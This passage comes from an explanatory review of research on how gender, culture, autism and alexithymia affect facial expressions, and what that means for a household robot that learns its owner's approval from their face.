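Men furrowed their brows more often and for longer than women did. When men pulled their lip corners down, they also kept them down for longer, so the difference was not simply that women were more expressive.

The difference in smiling was statistically significant in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in France or China. The difference in brow furrowing was significant only in Germany and the United Kingdom. No country showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Viewers in each country watched a different set of advertisements, so the variation between countries could come from the viewers, the advertisements or both. The software may also have affected the results slightly, since its agreement with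 human coders differed more between women and men for smiles than for furrowed brows.

If a robot scores a face by subtracting the brow furrow from the smile, as in the earlier example, men will get lower scores on average and look harder to please, though it is not clear that they are. McDuff and colleagues note that people may furrow their brows at an advertisement because they are thinking or confused, and the analysis didn't include how much each viewer liked each advertisement. Women may have liked the advertisements more, smiled more readily at the ones they liked, or smiled more regardless of what they thought.

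### Comparing feelings as well as faces

To choose between those explanations, researchers have to ask people what they felt. Kring and Gordon (1998), in *Sex Differences in Emotion*, asked people this after showing them film clips meant to produce sadness, disgust, fear, anger and happiness. Women were more expressive than men, but the two groups reported similar feelings. According to Chentsova Dutton and Tsai (2007), this result was an exception, because in most studies women also report feeling emotions more often and more intensely. On that evidence, a difference in facial expressions could reflect a difference in how strongly people show their feelings, in the feelings themselves, or in both.

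Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* that the difference in expressivity between women and men depends on the emotion. They filmed 75 men and 73 women in South Korea who watched joyful, frightening, sad and neutral clips and then rated how they had felt. Women showed more positive expression during the joyful clips. The test statistics imply that in a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman would have shown more about 68% of the time. The corresponding figure for the joy ratings was 59%, which was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.06). That isn't evidence that women and men felt the same amount of joy, but the difference in their faces was clearly larger than the difference in their ratings, as one would expect if women show more on their faces than men do for the same amount of joy.

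During the frightening clips, women reported more fear than men and showed more negative expression, so the difference in their faces may have reflected a difference in feeling. During the sad clips, women reported more sadness, but their faces did not differ reliably from men's, so a robot comparing faces would have missed the difference in sadness.

Choi and colleagues also compared ratings with faces across people. The correlation was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness, though the correlation for sadness was not reliably different from zero. The correlation for anxiety was 0.31 among men and 0.11 among women, but with groups this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

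For a robot that learns from faces, it matters most whether women's and men's faces track their own feelings equally well, but there is less evidence on this. One experiment in Reisenzein and colleagues' review recorded muscle activity while people looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Within individual women, activity in the smiling muscle correlated 0.36 with how pleasant they found the pictures, compared with 0.04 within individual men. Activity in the frowning muscle correlated with displeasure in both groups, at 0.29 for women and 0.40 for men. Results from muscle recordings have often been inconsistent, but if this one held more widely, a robot that relied on smiles would learn much less from men than from women, and one that also used frowns would treat the groups more evenly.

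### Why gender is a poor substitute for measuring the person

Giving the robot one setting for women and another for men would help very little, because the two groups overlap so much in how much they smile. If smiling is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.41 means that about 34% of women smile less than the average man, and that the man smiles more in 39% of randomly chosen pairs of a woman and a man. Similarly, based on McDuff and colleagues' figures, if there were equal numbers of women and men, someone who guessed that every smiling video showed a woman would be right 57% of the time.

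Earlier video of a person would help a robot predict their expressivity much more than knowing their gender would. When d is 0.41, gender explains about 4% of the variation in smiling, so knowing it reduces the typical error in guessing how much someone smiles by 2%. Kavanagh and colleagues' correlation of 0.55 implies that five minutes of video of someone, recorded at least four months earlier, would reduce the typical error in guessing their facial movement by 16%. The comparison is loose because the two figures concern different measures.

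Settings based on group averages would also harm the people who most need help. If a robot gives women's smiles less weight because women smile more on average, it will discount the few smiles of a woman with a very still face, when it should give them more weight. It will also give extra weight to the smiles of a man who smiles constantly.

Gender may not be the right category. In a second study, Kring and Gordon found that the difference between women and men depended on people's gender-role characteristics and on how expressive their families were. Although a robot can't tell how expressive its owner's family was, it can observe how expressive the owner is.

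Human labels can introduce gender bias even when a robot's builder has left gender out. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau showed 48 students faces with angry, sad, frightened or disgusted expressions, each with an explanation such as "got yelled at by the boss". When the students later made snap judgements of the faces without the explanations, they were more likely to call the women "emotional" and to decide that the men were "having a bad day". The students didn't rate how displeased the people looked. But an annotator who thinks this way could attribute a woman's frown to her temperament and a man's to the robot's mistake, and the reaction mapping would learn the distinction.

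### Which of the five differences are involved

Most of this evidence concerns gain. Some people's faces track pleasure but not displeasure, which suggests that each teacher may need more than one gain. That pattern and men's greater tendency to furrow their brows are also partly differences in which movements go with which evaluations. None of these studies shows that one gender smiles at failures and the other at successes, so they give no reason to reverse the sign for either.

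Noise is harder to assess because a count of facial movements combines it with gain. To separate them, researchers would have to record the same person's reactions to many events and ask what the person thought of each.

Differences in resting level appear mainly in the data that researchers exclude. Choi and colleagues excluded seven of 158 participants because the software gave their faces abnormally high scores throughout. The recordings showed that it had misclassified eyebrow shape or make-up as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and the resting shape of the lips as disgust. A household robot may belong to someone whom a study would exclude for this reason.

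Little of this research covers how quickly people react. Kavanagh and colleagues list the speed of facial movements and people's response times among the topics still to be explored, so a robot's builder can't assume that people with equally expressive faces react equally fast.

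## Differences between cultures

McDuff and colleagues found that women smiled more than men in some countries but not clearly in others, so where a teacher grew up may also matter. Builders often sell a robot far from where they collected its training data. The new owners might make the same facial movements more or less strongly than the people in the data, or use different movements for the same feelings. Rescaling the scores could be enough if only the strength differs, but if the meanings differ, the builder has to record new people and find out what they felt.

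### Display rules

Psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed that cultures share a set of expressions but teach different display rules. Ekman (1993) defines these as a culture's prescriptions about who can show which emotions, to whom and when. On this account, disgust produces the same facial movements in everyone, but people learn to weaken, exaggerate or hide them depending on who is present. For example, a host whose robot spills the soup might grimace if she is alone with it but smile if her boss is at the table.

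A rule that weakens expressions lowers the gain, g, while it applies, as other kinds of suppression do. A rule to cover annoyance with a smile can make g negative.

### The film study

The best-known evidence for display rules comes from Friesen's 1972 doctoral dissertation, which Ekman supervised. American and Japanese students watched stressful films. In the usual account, the two groups made similar faces when alone, but the Japanese students masked their negative expressions with smiles when an experimenter was present. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) repeats this account.

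Crivelli and Fridlund, in *Inside-Out*, give a different account of the experiment. They say the students watched the films alone, then watched with an experimenter, and finally answered the experimenter's questions while the films played again. By their account, the two groups' faces were similar when the students watched alone or with the experimenter, and differed only during the interview. They say that Ekman repeatedly described just two conditions and attributed the difference to watching in company. Ekman acknowledged the missing condition in a 2017 reply, but he put the interview before the shared viewing and still said the faces differed during the shared viewing.

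Fridlund has long defended a rival theory, in which facial movements are signals to other people rather than displays of inner emotion, so he isn't a neutral critic. The dissertation is unpublished, which makes the dispute hard to check. But even in his account, the groups differed while a person of higher status was questioning them. If that carries over to robots, a robot that stops to ask how it is doing may get more polite smiles than one that works in silence.

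Crivelli and Fridlund also argue that the experiment couldn't have demonstrated display rules, because nobody could establish that the two groups felt the same. Japanese and American students may have felt differently about the films, the experimenter or taking part in research. Ekman himself later suggested that some people follow display rules even when alone, so a robot builder can't assume that a recording of someone alone shows what their face does without those rules.

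Matsumoto and Kupperbusch ran a similar film study in 2001 but grouped people by their own values instead of their nationality. *Evidence for universality in phenomenological emotion response system coherence*, by Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopmann (2007), summarises one result. When emotions were strong and an experimenter was present, people with individualistic values who felt more also showed more, while people with collectivistic values who felt more showed less. This is some of the evidence that comes closest to showing a real teacher C, whose gain is negative. But as described, the result seems to compare different people, so it doesn't establish that any one person's expressions shrink as their feelings grow.

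### Norms and faces in many countries

Researchers often classify cultures as individualist or collectivist. Individualist cultures encourage people to look after themselves and their immediate family, while collectivist cultures encourage people to belong to groups that look after them in exchange for loyalty.

In *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008), David Matsumoto and his colleagues surveyed people in 32 countries about their display rules. Across countries, people favored some restraint overall, but approved of showing more emotion to members of their own groups than to outsiders. People in individualist and collectivist cultures differed in how much expression they approved of and in which emotions they thought suitable for which company. Nobody knows whether owners would treat a household robot as a member of their own group, an outsider or neither. Answers to questionnaires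 about expression also may not match what people's faces do. Crivelli and Fridlund complain that "display rule" originally meant a process that changes an expression on its way to the face, and that researchers now use it for opinions about manners.

The largest study in Gallant and colleagues' review used webcams to record 740,984 people in 12 countries as they watched television advertisements. People in more individualist countries furrowed their brows more overall. They also smiled more in market-research facilities, but at home, people from more collectivist countries smiled more. A builder who makes a home robot more sensitive to the smiles of people from collectivist cultures, assuming that they show less, might therefore be correcting in the wrong direction. The large sample makes the average for each country precise, but any link with individualism still depends on a comparison of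 12 countries.

Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people from different cultures produce expressions. By their table, 14 of the 21 found a cultural difference. All four studies of posed expressions found one, as did eight of the 14 studies of spontaneous expressions. The reviewers conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely shared across cultures and that culture shapes deliberate ones more. A robot trained on acted expressions may therefore learn local habits that are weaker in everyday reactions.

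The seven studies that found no difference deserve a closer look:

- Japanese and American babies made the same kinds of faces when an adult restrained their arms, although the two groups differed in how quickly they responded.
- Two papers on European American, Chinese and Japanese babies found largely similar expressions in situations meant to cause fear and anger, though one noted that culture seemed to affect their intensity.
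- Two papers compared Hmong American and European American students who were reliving emotional events. One found that the groups differed only in one type of smile, and the other found the same pattern of differences between women and men in both groups.
- Olympic athletes from different cultures made similar faces on winning or losing.
- A study of images from the internet found that people in different cultures produced the same 17 mixed expressions, such as happy surprise.

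These results are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. The seven papers probably cover only five sets of data, because the two on fear and anger each describe 72 babies and the two on reliving emotions each describe 98 students. Samples of this size can easily miss moderate differences, and some of the papers did find smaller differences.

Another paper on 84 Olympic athletes found that within a few seconds of their first reaction, athletes from collectivist cultures masked their emotions more, while those from individualist cultures expressed them more. A robot that looks only at the first moments after an event might therefore see smaller differences in expressivity between its owners than one that watches for longer. It would also miss the reactions of people who notice the event late, as many of the coffee robot's customers did.

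The differences in the review vary in direction. Athletes from collectivist countries expressed shame more strongly than those from individualist ones. Chinese boys smiled more intensely when they played a computer game as part of a team than when they played alone, whereas Dutch boys did not. In one study, American babies lowered their brows more than Japanese and Chinese babies did. Display rules are unlikely to explain that difference, since babies have had little time to learn them.

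### A model that failed in Japan

The most useful study for robot builders is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, in which Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model fitted to faces in one country works in another. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes, landscapes and other subjects. After each video, participants chose from 34 emotion words and rated how strongly they felt each emotion they chose. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, mostly in North America and Europe, and the Japanese survey had 61.

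The researchers described each recording with 102 numbers. Some came from raters in the United States, who watched two-second clips and ticked the emotions they thought they saw. The rest came from a neural network trained on similar judgements by English speakers in India. The numbers therefore measure how strongly a face gives English speakers an impression of an emotion such as joy, rather than how far a particular muscle moves.

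For each country, a linear model then used the average expressions in response to a video to predict the average feelings that viewers reported. The researchers applied each country's model to the other country, first with the original numbers and then with scaled ones. To scale a number, they subtracted its mean in that country and divided by its standard deviation there. The table gives the correlations between predicted and reported feelings.

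| Where the model came from | Where it was applied | Original numbers | Scaled numbers | Model fitted locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Japan | United States | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The American model was useless in Japan without scaling, but with scaling it did nearly as well as a model fitted there. Scaling made almost no difference to comparisons among the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Poland, Portugal and the rest of Europe.

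Cowen and colleagues attribute most of the failure to differences in intensity, which varied by expression. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe, while a few others were up to 15% stronger in Japan. A uniform difference, such as Japanese viewers showing half as much of everything, could not explain the failure, because halving every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged.

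A robot can confuse approval with disapproval when two countries differ more in the strength of some facial movements than others, even if each movement means the same thing in both. Suppose a robot scores approval as the strength of a smile minus the strength of a furrowed brow, and people in two countries equally enjoy watching it solve a fiddly puzzle. In one country they smile at 1.6 and furrow at 1.2, so the score is +0.4. In the other they also furrow at 1.2 but smile at only 1.0, so the score is −0.2 and the robot records displeasure. Increasing its overall sensitivity would make that score more negative, so the builder has to scale smiles and furrows separately.

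Besides correcting for intensity, scaling removes differences in resting level by subtracting the mean. These differences include any tendency of the raters or the network to see a particular emotion in relaxed faces. The reported correlations reflect both the subtraction and the division, so they don't show how much each contributed. The researchers did check that the faces in North America and Europe physically moved more, and that the ratings weren't biased by racial group.

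### From averages to one person's face

The correlations in the table are far higher than a household robot could achieve. They describe averages over many viewers, corrected for the error from having only a few viewers per video. A single recording predicted the average feeling about a video with a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

The figures 0.14 and 0.80 can both be right because Cowen and colleagues got 0.80 by correcting 0.14. They estimated that one Japanese recording captures 3.1% of the relevant variation in the average expression, so the highest correlation one recording could reach is the square root of 0.031, or about 0.18. Dividing 0.14 by 0.18 gives roughly 0.8. The corrected figure is therefore an estimate of the correlation with a very large number of Japanese viewers, whereas the study had about six recordings per video. By the researchers'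 formula, capturing half of that variation would take about 31 Japanese recordings or six American ones.

If the same correction applies to the scaled American model, its 0.67 would fall to about 0.12 for a single Japanese recording. Both a scaled foreign model and a local one would then perform poorly on one reaction from one person, so the foreign model would be almost as good as the local one.

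However, a robot needs to know what its owner feels, not what the average person in the country would feel. Cowen and colleagues also compared people's reported feelings with their own expressions and with other people's. Of the variation in reported feelings that expressions could explain, 70% was specific to the individual. They attribute 24% of the variation to what people shared with viewers in the other country and the remaining 6% to what they shared only with compatriots, although a figure caption gives 19% and 11%.

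The study has other limits that matter to a builder:

- Its 61 Japanese participants watched an average of 274 videos each, so a few unusual people could have affected the results. They were also older than the English-language participants and more often men.
- The instructions included "Use your face expressively", which the researchers added because some people in a pilot had held back. This may have suspended the very display rules in question, and people in the two countries may have taken it differently. Robot owners won't have had any such instruction.
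- Before testing a model abroad, the researchers used the ratings from both countries to adjust for differences in how people use emotion words. A builder who had only video from a new country couldn't do this.
- The lead author and several others work for Hume AI, a company that measures emotional expression and has a commercial interest in faces being readable across cultures.

### Intensity or meaning

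Researchers still disagree about whether cultures differ mainly in how strongly people show their feelings or in what their facial movements mean.

Cowen and colleagues' scaling result is strong evidence that the two countries differ in the intensity of their expressions. If the expressions had had unrelated meanings, scaling would not have raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.67. The researchers also used separate software to detect 36 facial actions, such as raised brows. These actions went with 12 kinds of emotional expression in very similar ways in the two countries (r = 0.84).

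Studies of images and videos from the internet also suggest that facial expressions are largely similar across cultures. *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2018) considers 16,384 theoretically possible facial configurations and, according to Gallant and colleagues, found only eight specific to certain cultures. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) reports that people around the world use similar expressions in similar social situations. This finding isn't fully independent of the study with Japanese viewers, because Google researchers worked on both.

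Supporters of shared meanings can accept that some emotions lack a distinctive facial expression, as Keltner and Cordaro do in a published *Debate* with colleagues. The two suggest that awe is easy to recognise in the voice but that its facial display may not be reliable on its own.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading proponent of the opposing view, argues that people learn their emotion concepts from their culture and that the same facial movement can mean very different things in different cultures and situations. On this view, rescaling a scowl wouldn't show whether it meant anger or concentration.

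Rachael Jack and her colleagues support this view using reverse correlation. They show people randomly generated faces, ask which emotion each one expresses, and use the answers to work out the face each person has in mind for each emotion. Crivelli and Fridlund report that European and East Asian students' answers did not fit the theory that expressions are universal. They add that people in African and Melanesian societies did not match faces to emotions the way the theory predicts.

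Critics can also object that the 102 numbers Cowen and colleagues used to measure expressions might miss a Japanese expression that meant nothing to English-speaking raters. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that Japanese raters might have revealed further kinds of expression, and that they designed the study to detect similarities. They still found some differences in form. Japanese viewers expressed interest more strongly around the eyes and mouth, with raised brows and puckered lips. A robot that treats raised brows as a sign of alarm could mistake their interest for worry.

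Posed expressions also differ in form. Gallant and colleagues reviewed a study of five cultures in which open-mouthed lip puckers were characteristic of some positive emotions in India, and a lowered head was characteristic of some negative ones in China. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* describes research in which Canadians typically raised their cheeks when posing a smile but Gabonese participants did not. Software that counts a smile only when the cheeks are raised would be unfair to people who have learned to smile without raising them.

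Jack's experiments concern the faces people expect to see, while Cowen and colleagues studied the faces people made, so people in two countries could react in much the same way and still picture anger differently. Intensity seems to explain most, but not all, of the difference between webcam reactions in Japan and the West. Even after scaling, the American model explained only about 70% as much of the variation in Japanese feelings as the local model did (0.67² divided by 0.80²). There is much less evidence about everyday reactions elsewhere, and a result for Japan may not hold for other countries in Asia.

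Barrett's point about situations matters for a robot even if she is wrong about cultures. Laughter at a robot's mistake could look the same in Tokyo and Chicago, and the robot could still misread it as approval in both cities.

### Who labels the faces

People's expectations matter most when a robot builder pays them to label video. In *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Dynamic Ratings of Positive and Negative Natural Emotional Behaviour*, Sneddon, McKeown and colleagues (2011) showed 228 people in Northern Ireland, Serbia, Guatemala and Peru 12 clips of people from the United Kingdom in emotional conversations. The researchers filtered the sound so that viewers couldn't make out the words. Viewers moved a marker between "very strongly negative" and "very strongly positive" as they watched.

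In all 12 clips, the four groups agreed on whether the emotion was positive or negative on average. In 11, they differed in how strong they thought it was, and viewers from Northern Ireland gave the most extreme ratings in most clips. The groups also usually agreed on when the emotion rose and fell, but in one clip the Peruvian ratings moved slightly against the other three. Labels of approval or disapproval may therefore transfer between countries better than ratings of strength.

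The wording of the question put to annotators can also affect what the robot learns. In *American–Japanese Cultural Differences in Judgements of Expression Intensity and Subjective Experience*, Matsumoto, Kasri and Kooken (1999) asked American and Japanese observers to rate separately how strong an expression looked and how strongly the person felt. The Americans gave higher ratings for the expression, while the Japanese gave higher ratings for the feeling. If a builder asks only "how strong is this reaction?", annotators in different countries may interpret the question differently, some rating the expression and others the feeling. The robot would then learn a difference between annotators as if it were a difference between teachers.

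### What nationality can tell a designer

Nationality is useful for deciding where to test. The American model's result in Japan shows that good performance in one country may not predict performance in another. A builder should try a pooled model on people in each place where it will be sold, and ask them what they felt. If the model fails, scaling each measurement with local data is a reasonable first fix. Comparing the scaled model with a locally fitted one will show how much the scaling failed to correct.

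An owner's country is a poor guide to how expressive that owner is. Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopmann (2007) analysed reports of emotional events from 2,921 people in 37 countries, including whether they had laughed, cried or changed their expression. The vast majority of the variation was within countries. These reports relied on people's memories of their own reactions, but Cowen and colleagues also found far more variation between individuals than between countries in their recordings.

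Large studies can make small differences between countries look important. Matsumoto et al. (2001) warn that a statistically significant difference between cultures may not help predict what individuals do, and that treating it as meaningful can create or reinforce stereotypes. Suppose two groups of 370,000 people differ in expressivity by one hundredth of a standard deviation. The difference would be highly significant on a standard test, but a random person from the more expressive group would outscore a random person from the other group only 50.3% of the time.

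Nationality may not identify the relevant culture either. Gallant and colleagues' review includes a study in which children from the French Riviera were better at producing expressions on request than children from Paris. In another, Chinese girls adopted by families in the United States showed more disgust than girls in China, so upbringing may matter even when ancestry is the same. Inferring an owner's culture from their appearance would miss such differences.

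Using different settings for each country would still fail the least expressive people in each one, because people within a country also differ in how expressive they are. Separate settings for women and men would have the same problem.

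## Autistic teachers

A robot trained on non-autistic faces may misread autistic owners. This seems to have more to do with which facial movements go with which feelings than with how much their faces move. Autism is a developmental difference that affects communication and social interaction and usually involves focused interests and repetitive behaviour.

Clinicians diagnose autism partly from people's facial expressions. Jacques, Courchesne and colleagues (2022) point out in *Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?* that the current diagnostic criteria mention a lack of facial expressions, and that standard assessments cover behaviors such as smiling back. People whose faces move in the usual way may therefore be less likely to be diagnosed, so comparisons of diagnosed and undiagnosed people will show some difference in facial expressivity simply because of how autism is diagnosed.

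Researchers also disagree about how to describe autistic expressions. Many papers call them impaired, awkward or bizarre. Jacques and colleagues think these words reflect observers' poor understanding and prefer to record that the observer couldn't tell what the expression meant.

### How large the differences are

*Alexithymia and Atypical Facial Expressions in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Trevisan, 2018) pooled 39 studies, with a total of 684 autistic people and 674 others. In the table, g is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, much like d earlier. A negative value means that autistic people scored lower. The last column converts g into a comparison of two randomly chosen people, one from each group, assuming normal distributions.

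| What the studies measured | g (95% confidence interval) | Autistic person scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| How often or how long expressions appeared | −0.38 (−0.70 to −0.07) | 61% of pairs |
| Intensity | −0.06 (−0.22 to 0.09) | 52% |
| Reaction time | 0.09 (−0.29 to 0.47) | 48% |
| Accuracy of posed expressions | −0.33 (−0.51 to −0.15) | 59% |
| Accuracy of unprompted mimicry | −0.55 (−0.90 to −0.21) | 65% |
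| Quality, mostly as observers rated it | −1.03 (−1.33 to −0.73) | 77% |
| Fit with the social situation | −1.27 (−1.93 to −0.60) | 81% |

Autistic people showed expressions somewhat less often than other people, but about as strongly. The largest differences were in how their expressions looked to observers and whether they suited the occasion. These ratings depend on the observer as well as the face, and in most of the research the observers weren't autistic.

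Results also varied between studies, from −2.37 to +0.76 for frequency and duration. With all seven measures combined, the difference was −0.73 for autistic people with an intellectual disability and −0.20 for those with IQs in the normal range. A builder who tests a robot only with the second group may therefore underestimate how badly it will do with some owners.

The reaction-time result is weak evidence because it comes from five studies with 73 autistic participants. Several of the studies used startling noises, smells or pictures of faces, which are hard to miss, so they don't show how long an autistic owner takes to react to a mug in the wrong cupboard.

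Hardly any of this research involves robots. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments* (Briot, Pizano and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that used automated face analysis, and only one of the original studies it lists filmed people with a robot. That study compared 11 autistic children with 8 others and detected less sadness and disgust in the autistic group. The reviewers rated its quality as low.

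### Which movements differ

In *Mismatching Expressions*, 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posed anger, happiness and sadness in front of a phone with a depth camera. They posed each emotion 16 times silently at the sound of a beep and 16 times while saying a set sentence. Software scored 44 facial movements from 0 to 1 in every frame. The researchers also accounted for each person's alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings.

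| Posed emotion | Autistic participants did less of this | Autistic participants did more of this |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Lowering the brow | Raising the upper lip; turning the mouth corners down (in silence) |
| Happiness | Smiling, raising the cheeks, narrowing the eyes, lowering the brow | Pushing the lips forward; puffing the cheeks (in silence) |
| Sadness | Turning the mouth corners down (in speech) | Raising the upper lip |

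The groups differed most in how they expressed happiness. At the peak of the silent expressions, about 45% of the movements differed for happiness, compared with less than 5% for anger or sadness.

A robot that relied on a lowered brow to detect anger would underestimate these autistic participants' anger, although their mouths showed it. Software that recognizes a smile only when the cheeks rise would also discount some of their smiles, as it would with the Gabonese participants.

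When participants spoke happily, the autistic group smiled less, mainly at the start of the sentence, but lowered their brows less throughout. Their mouths also moved more jerkily when they expressed anger silently, but not when they spoke. These results don't show how quickly people react to events, because beeps told participants when to move.

Posed expressions may be a poor guide to what a robot would see. The researchers mention an experiment in which autistic people's happy faces were harder to recognise only when posed, so their own study may exaggerate the differences. In Trevisan's analysis, however, the groups differed more in unprompted expressions (g = −0.38) than in requested ones (−0.16), though those figures again combine several kinds of measurement.

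### Similar movement, less separation

Muscle recordings also suggest that autistic and non-autistic people don't differ mainly in how much their faces move. According to *Mismatching Expressions*, most studies that used electrodes found similar levels of muscle activity in both groups. But two studies found that autistic children's expressions differed less from one emotion to another, for example between positive and negative emotions.

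The second finding comes from two small studies. Trevisan lists one as an observation of 18 young children at play, not as a muscle recording. The other tested 17 autistic young people, aged about 17 on average, as they watched clips of emotional faces.

If the finding is right, though, it creates a problem that turning up the robot's sensitivity can't solve. Two more fictional teachers, D and E, move their faces by the same amount.

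| | Smile | Lowered brow | Total movement | Smile minus brow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D approves | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| D disapproves | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| E approves | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| E disapproves | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

Suppose the score in the last column has noise with a spread of 0.5 for both teachers. A robot that takes any positive score as approval reads a single reaction correctly 99% of the time from D and 66% from E. Multiplying E's scores by six would make E's averages equal to D's, but it would also multiply the noise by six, so the robot would still read E's reactions correctly 66% of the time.

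Now suppose that E's upper lip rises by 1 when E is annoyed and stays still otherwise, again with noise of 0.5. A robot that watched the lip would be right 84% of the time. E has a low gain on the old score only because that score uses the wrong movements. To serve E, the builder has to change the reaction mapping, which means finding out what E's face does when E is pleased and when E is annoyed. (There may be no such movement, of course, in which case the robot needs some other source of information.)

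### Alexithymia

Alexithymia may explain some of what researchers have attributed to autism. *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production* (Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham, 2016) cites estimates that it affects about 50% of autistic people and 13% of other people. A study that doesn't measure alexithymia can easily mistake its effects for those of autism.

*Mismatching Expressions* found that people with more alexithymia smiled more when they spoke angrily and turned their mouth corners down more when they spoke happily. In an exploratory analysis, alexithymia helped predict how much a person's angry and happy faces differed, but autistic traits did not. So teachers like E may have alexithymia, whether or not they are autistic.

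Alexithymia may also be linked to less facial expression. Trevisan and colleagues filmed 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children watching 12 minutes of emotional video clips, and parents filled in questionnaires about their children's alexithymia and autistic traits. Children with more alexithymia showed less expression overall (r = −0.49), but autistic traits had no clear link with overall expression (r = −0.12). Children with more alexithymia also showed fewer negative expressions (r = −0.37), but not clearly fewer positive ones (r = −0.13). Gross and colleagues' film study found a similar pattern in less expressive people.

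This is a small study, and 34 children were too few to check whether the link held among the autistic children alone. There are two further reasons for caution:

- The alexithymia questionnaire partly asks parents how their child expresses feelings. A child with a still face might get a high score for that reason alone.
- The software detected negative expressions 48% of the time in non-autistic children and 60% of the time in autistic children, which seems a lot for clips that the researchers chose to be entertaining. It may have mistaken concentration or a resting face for displeasure. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

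Trevisan's dissertation adds some support from non-autistic undergraduates. Those with more alexithymia showed less spontaneous expression when they watched clips or told emotional stories, and so did those with more symptoms of depression.

People with alexithymia don't necessarily feel less. Trevisan and colleagues note that the body can respond emotionally when the face doesn't. But alexithymia makes it harder to check a robot's readings, because these teachers find questions like "How did that make you feel?" difficult. "Should the robot do that again?" may be easier to answer, and it is closer to the information the robot needs.

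### Some autistic people show more

Averages hide how much autistic people differ in expressivity. *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder* notes evidence that some autistic people are at least as expressive as non-autistic people. Jacques and colleagues describe a study in which 124 autistic people aged 6 to 54 watched funny videos. The researchers classed 89 as under-responsive and 35 as over-responsive. A robot that amplified every autistic owner's reactions would overstate the reactions of people like those 35 even more.

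Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production*, looked for such subgroups in 27 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults. Software scored each participant's overall facial movement from 0 to 100 as they viewed 32 photographs of people in emotional situations. A clustering algorithm, which puts similar people together, then divided each group in two.

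| Cluster | People | Median movement score |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic, less expressive | 19 | 6.6 |
| Autistic, more expressive | 8 | 40.1 |
| Non-autistic, less expressive | 39 | 2.8 |
| Non-autistic, more expressive | 18 | 26.0 |

About three in ten people in each group fell into the more expressive cluster. In the less expressive clusters, autistic people moved their faces more than non-autistic people did (p = 0.03).

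These clusters probably aren't distinct types of people, so the range of scores is more informative than the line dividing them. The algorithm had to put everyone in one of two clusters, and the more expressive people didn't resemble one another much. On a measure of fit where 1 is ideal and 0 means a person is between clusters, the more expressive people averaged 0.14 in the autistic group and 0.20 in the other group.

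More movement may not mean more information either. Among the less expressive autistic participants, those who moved their faces more were worse at identifying the emotions in the photographs. One explanation Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues suggest is that people who found the task hard were concentrating or worrying, in which case their movement would be noise to a robot.

The study also found that in all four clusters, participants' expressions nearly always matched the mood of the photograph. However, the software counted smiles as positive and furrowed brows as negative for everyone, which may not be accurate for autistic people.

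How much emotion someone's face shows also depends on who they are with. Briot and colleagues describe a study in which autistic children smiled less than other children during conversations. The strangers who talked to the autistic children smiled less too, so some of the difference may have come from the conversation itself.

### Who misreads whom

Observers sometimes can't tell whether an autistic person's expression is positive or negative, and a robot that learns from facial expressions needs to know at least that. Jacques and colleagues filmed 37 autistic and 39 non-autistic children, aged two to four, playing for about half an hour with objects chosen to interest autistic children. Two coders, who didn't know which children were autistic, labelled every expression as positive, negative, neutral or "unknown", which meant they saw an emotion but couldn't tell which kind.

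The groups did not differ reliably in positive, negative or neutral expressions. But the coders used "unknown" for 43% of the autistic children and for none of the others. These expressions took up only 14 seconds per autistic child on average, though that was about 12% of the time in which the coders saw any emotion at all. (The study may have missed other differences. In the most structured part of the session, autistic children showed positive expressions for 59 seconds on average and the others for 104, but this fell short of the researchers' strict threshold.)

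The children's faces may be unclear, or the coders may not have known how to read them. The sociologist Damian Milton argues that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because each group finds the other's way of experiencing and expressing things unfamiliar. He calls this the double empathy problem. On this view, the difficulty does not lie with autistic people alone.

If that is right, non-autistic people should have trouble reading autistic faces. If autistic people also share a way of expressing themselves, they should read one another better than non-autistic people read them.

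Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, tested both ideas. They photographed 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing six emotions, and showed each photograph for 0.8 seconds to 14 autistic and 13 non-autistic observers. Observers chose the right emotion for 54% of the non-autistic faces and 51% of the autistic ones, where guessing would give 17%. The gap was similar for both groups of observers, so the autistic observers had no advantage with autistic faces.

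Brewer and colleagues conclude that autistic people's expressions tend to vary by individual rather than follow a shared autistic pattern. In support of this, the few autistic observers who saw photographs of themselves recognised 63% of their own expressions but 50% of other autistic people's. Non-autistic observers also seemed to do better with their own faces, so this advantage may be true of people in general.

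A gap of three percentage points is small, and other evidence conflicts with it. *Posed vs. Genuine Facial Emotion Recognition and Expression in Autism* describes a study in which non-autistic judges read autistic faces more accurately than non-autistic ones, mainly because they recognised anger better, but found the autistic expressions less natural. According to Trevisan, that study had only six people in each group.

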